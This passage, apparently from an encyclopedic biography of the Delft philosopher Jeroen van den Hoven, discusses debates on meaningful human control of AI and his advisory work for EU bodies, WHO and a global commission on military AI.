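Kozlovski, who also works at Delft, has a different objection. To satisfy tracking, a system must identify the relevant reasons, weigh them and act on the result, but weighing does not always produce a single best action. He calls this "reasons underdetermination" and argues that it is a problem for both conditions. Suppose hiring software compares two applicants, one more experienced and the other more inventive, and neither is better overall. The software must still rank one first, and no reason on balance supports its choice. The manager who accepts the ranking may understand both the software and her own responsibility, and still be unable to tell the rejected applicant why the other got the job.

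Van den Hoven cannot easily dismiss this, because his own value pluralism implies that such cases are common. A single tie does not seem to threaten human control, since human managers face the same ties and nobody thinks they have lost control of their decisions. But software may break every tie in the same way, perhaps always in favour of experience, and thousands of arbitrary choices then add up to a hiring policy that nobody adopted.

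There is a partial reply in *Meaningful human control* (2021), which van den Hoven wrote with Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and other colleagues. They turn the two conditions into four properties that engineers can work on:

- Developers state explicitly in which morally sensitive situations the system may operate.
- The people and the software have compatible representations of each other and of their task.
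- Nobody carries more responsibility than their ability and authority to control the system allow.
- There are explicit links between what the software does and the actions of people who know that they are responsible.

If developers can foresee situations in which the reasons don't favour one option over another, they can exclude those situations or hand them to a person, so that at least somebody is making the choice. There is still no reason to prefer one option, and the approach works only if the software can recognise a tie.

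Other researchers have tried to measure control. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* treats tracking as a matter of degree, which lets engineers compare two designs even if neither is perfect. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines data on drivers' behaviour in partly automated cars with questionnaires about how much control they feel. Collecting both makes sense because a driver who feels in control may be wrong.

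### Advice to European institutions

Van den Hoven has advised public bodies for much of his time at Delft. Most of these bodies' publications are collective works, so they are better evidence of what he was willing to sign than of what he would have written alone.

He chaired the expert group that wrote the European Commission's *Options for Strengthening Responsible Research and Innovation* (2013). The group defined responsible research and innovation almost as van den Hoven does, and compared four policies: carrying on as before, funding responsible innovation through EU research programmes, coordinating the member states through voluntary codes and standards, and coordinating them through binding law. It preferred voluntary coordination combined with the extra funding. It expected binding law to produce the most uniform practice, but thought it costly and inflexible, and doubted that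 member states would support it or that the EU had the necessary powers. The EU has since chosen binding law for AI, in the AI Act of 2024, although that act mainly regulates products rather than the conduct of research.

He also sat on the Ethics Advisory Group of the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an independent EU authority. The supervisor announced the group's six members on 28 January 2016, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Luciano Floridi appointed to EU's new Ethics Advisory Group* (2016). The EDPS press release describes van den Hoven as acting dean of his faculty. He and three others wrote the group's *Towards a digital ethics* (2018).

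The authors argue that European data protection law fits badly with large-scale data analysis. The law requires organisations to collect only the data they need for a stated purpose, but analysts may not know the purpose until an algorithm has found a pattern. The authors start from the premise that human beings "are not identical to their data", which is close to van den Hoven's earlier argument that no file captures what the facts mean to the person.

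They also refuse to provide an ethical checklist, because people who complete one may think they have finished with ethics. Van den Hoven's own method ends in a list of requirements, which is compatible with this refusal if engineers write the list for a particular product, after arguing about its values, and are prepared to reopen it. *New EU Report Addressing Design for Values in the Digital Age*, a Delft Design for Values notice of 25 January 2018, already calls van den Hoven the institute's scientific director, so he took up that post earlier than the 2019 profile suggests.

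The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies advises the European Commission on a wider range of subjects. Van den Hoven was a member by January 2018. WHO and the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies still list him as a "permanent" member in biographies written in 2024 or later, but the Commission appoints members for fixed terms.

In March 2018, days after the paper on control appeared, the group issued a statement on AI, robotics and "autonomous" systems. The members put "autonomous" in quotation marks because they considered only human beings autonomous in the moral sense. They proposed nine principles, including dignity, responsibility and sustainability, and called for a common international framework of ethics and law. They also endorsed meaningful human control. Van den Hoven probably had some influence on this, but the phrase was already in wide use and the statement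 came from the whole group.

HCSS adds that he advises the Spanish government on ethical and social aspects of AI.

### Health

Van den Hoven belonged to the expert group behind the World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on AI for health. The experts agreed on six principles, beginning with human autonomy, meaning that people should remain in control of medical decisions. The group had about twenty members from different fields and countries, so the guidance is again a collective text.

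In March 2025 WHO designated the Delft Digital Ethics Centre, which he directs, as its first Collaborating Centre for the governance of AI in health. Collaborating Centres are outside institutions that support WHO's work. According to his WHO biography, he also co-directs a Responsible AI and Health Lab, which TU Delft runs with the software company SAS and Erasmus Medical Center, a university hospital in Rotterdam.

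On 29 January 2026 the Delft centre held an online workshop on AI and mental health for more than thirty experts. Stefan Buijsman, Caroline Figueroa and Leontien de Roode organised it, according to Mondai, a Delft AI organisation. WHO's *Towards responsible AI for mental health and well-being* (2026) does not mention van den Hoven, and the results should not be credited to him personally.

The participants worried about people, especially the young, who seek emotional support from chatbots not designed or tested for this purpose. They recommended that governments, health systems and companies treat the use of generative AI as a public mental health concern, and that assessments of AI products cover effects on mental health, including emotional dependence. They also wanted developers to design tools for mental health support together with clinicians and people who have experienced mental illness.

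Of the three recommendations, the advice on design is the hardest to apply to the chatbots that caused the worry. Design for values works best when designers know what a product is for. A company that builds a therapy app knows whom to invite to its design meetings. The makers of a general chatbot did not set out to build a therapist, but millions of people use it as one. The other two recommendations, which cover all generative AI, are better suited to products whose users decide what they are for.

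### The military commission

In 2024 van den Hoven became a commissioner of the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), which the Dutch government had launched in 2023. The commission had a chair and 17 commissioners, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to HCSS, which served as its secretariat, the commission ended its work in September 2025 by publishing *Responsible by Design*.

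Van den Hoven's role in this text is better documented than in most of the others. He helped to lead one of the commission's workstreams and was one of five commissioners on the drafting committee. The text clearly contains his ideas, including "responsibility by design", which means building ethical and legal compliance into a system from the earliest stage of development. The commissioners cite the 2018 paper and his work on design for values, and their list of abbreviations includes the "moral operational design domain", the 2021 paper's term for the situations in which a system may operate. They warn that people who supervise fast systems may become "rubber stampers". They also want developers to deal with risks early, because end users may have little ability to correct a flawed system. In 1994 he had made much the same argument about the crew of the USS Vincennes. These similarities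 do not show that he wrote any particular passage, since other commissioners have long held similar views.

The commissioners made five main recommendations. They want states to base military AI on ethical principles and international law, and to adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life. They call for a permanent international dialogue and a network of experts. They also ask states to agree, "at a legally binding level", that humans will keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This last recommendation is weaker than its wording suggests, because they also accept national policy declarations, which a later government can usually withdraw.

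States took up only part of this programme. The governments that met in A Coruña in February 2026 took note of the commission's work in their final document, published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Manoj Harjani and Mei Ching Liu compare the two texts in RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) and find that the summit document includes the recommendations on law and national policy but leaves out the nuclear agreement, the permanent dialogue and the expert network. Each state can largely carry out the included recommendations by itself and in its own way. By late February, 40 of the 85 states that attended had endorsed the document, but the United States and China had not.

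In his foreword to the commission's report, the chair, former South Korean foreign minister Byung-se Yun, mentions races towards artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. The foreword is not evidence of van den Hoven's own views on advanced AI. Van den Hoven also spoke in a plenary session on the responsible use of military AI at one of the summits, but HCSS summarises the commissioners' remarks jointly. Their points included teaching engineers ethics early and designing systems to match human values.

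### Honours

In 2009 van den Hoven won the World Technology Award for Ethics and the International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP) prize for ICT and society. In 2017 he became a knight in the Order of the Netherlands Lion, the highest Dutch civilian order.
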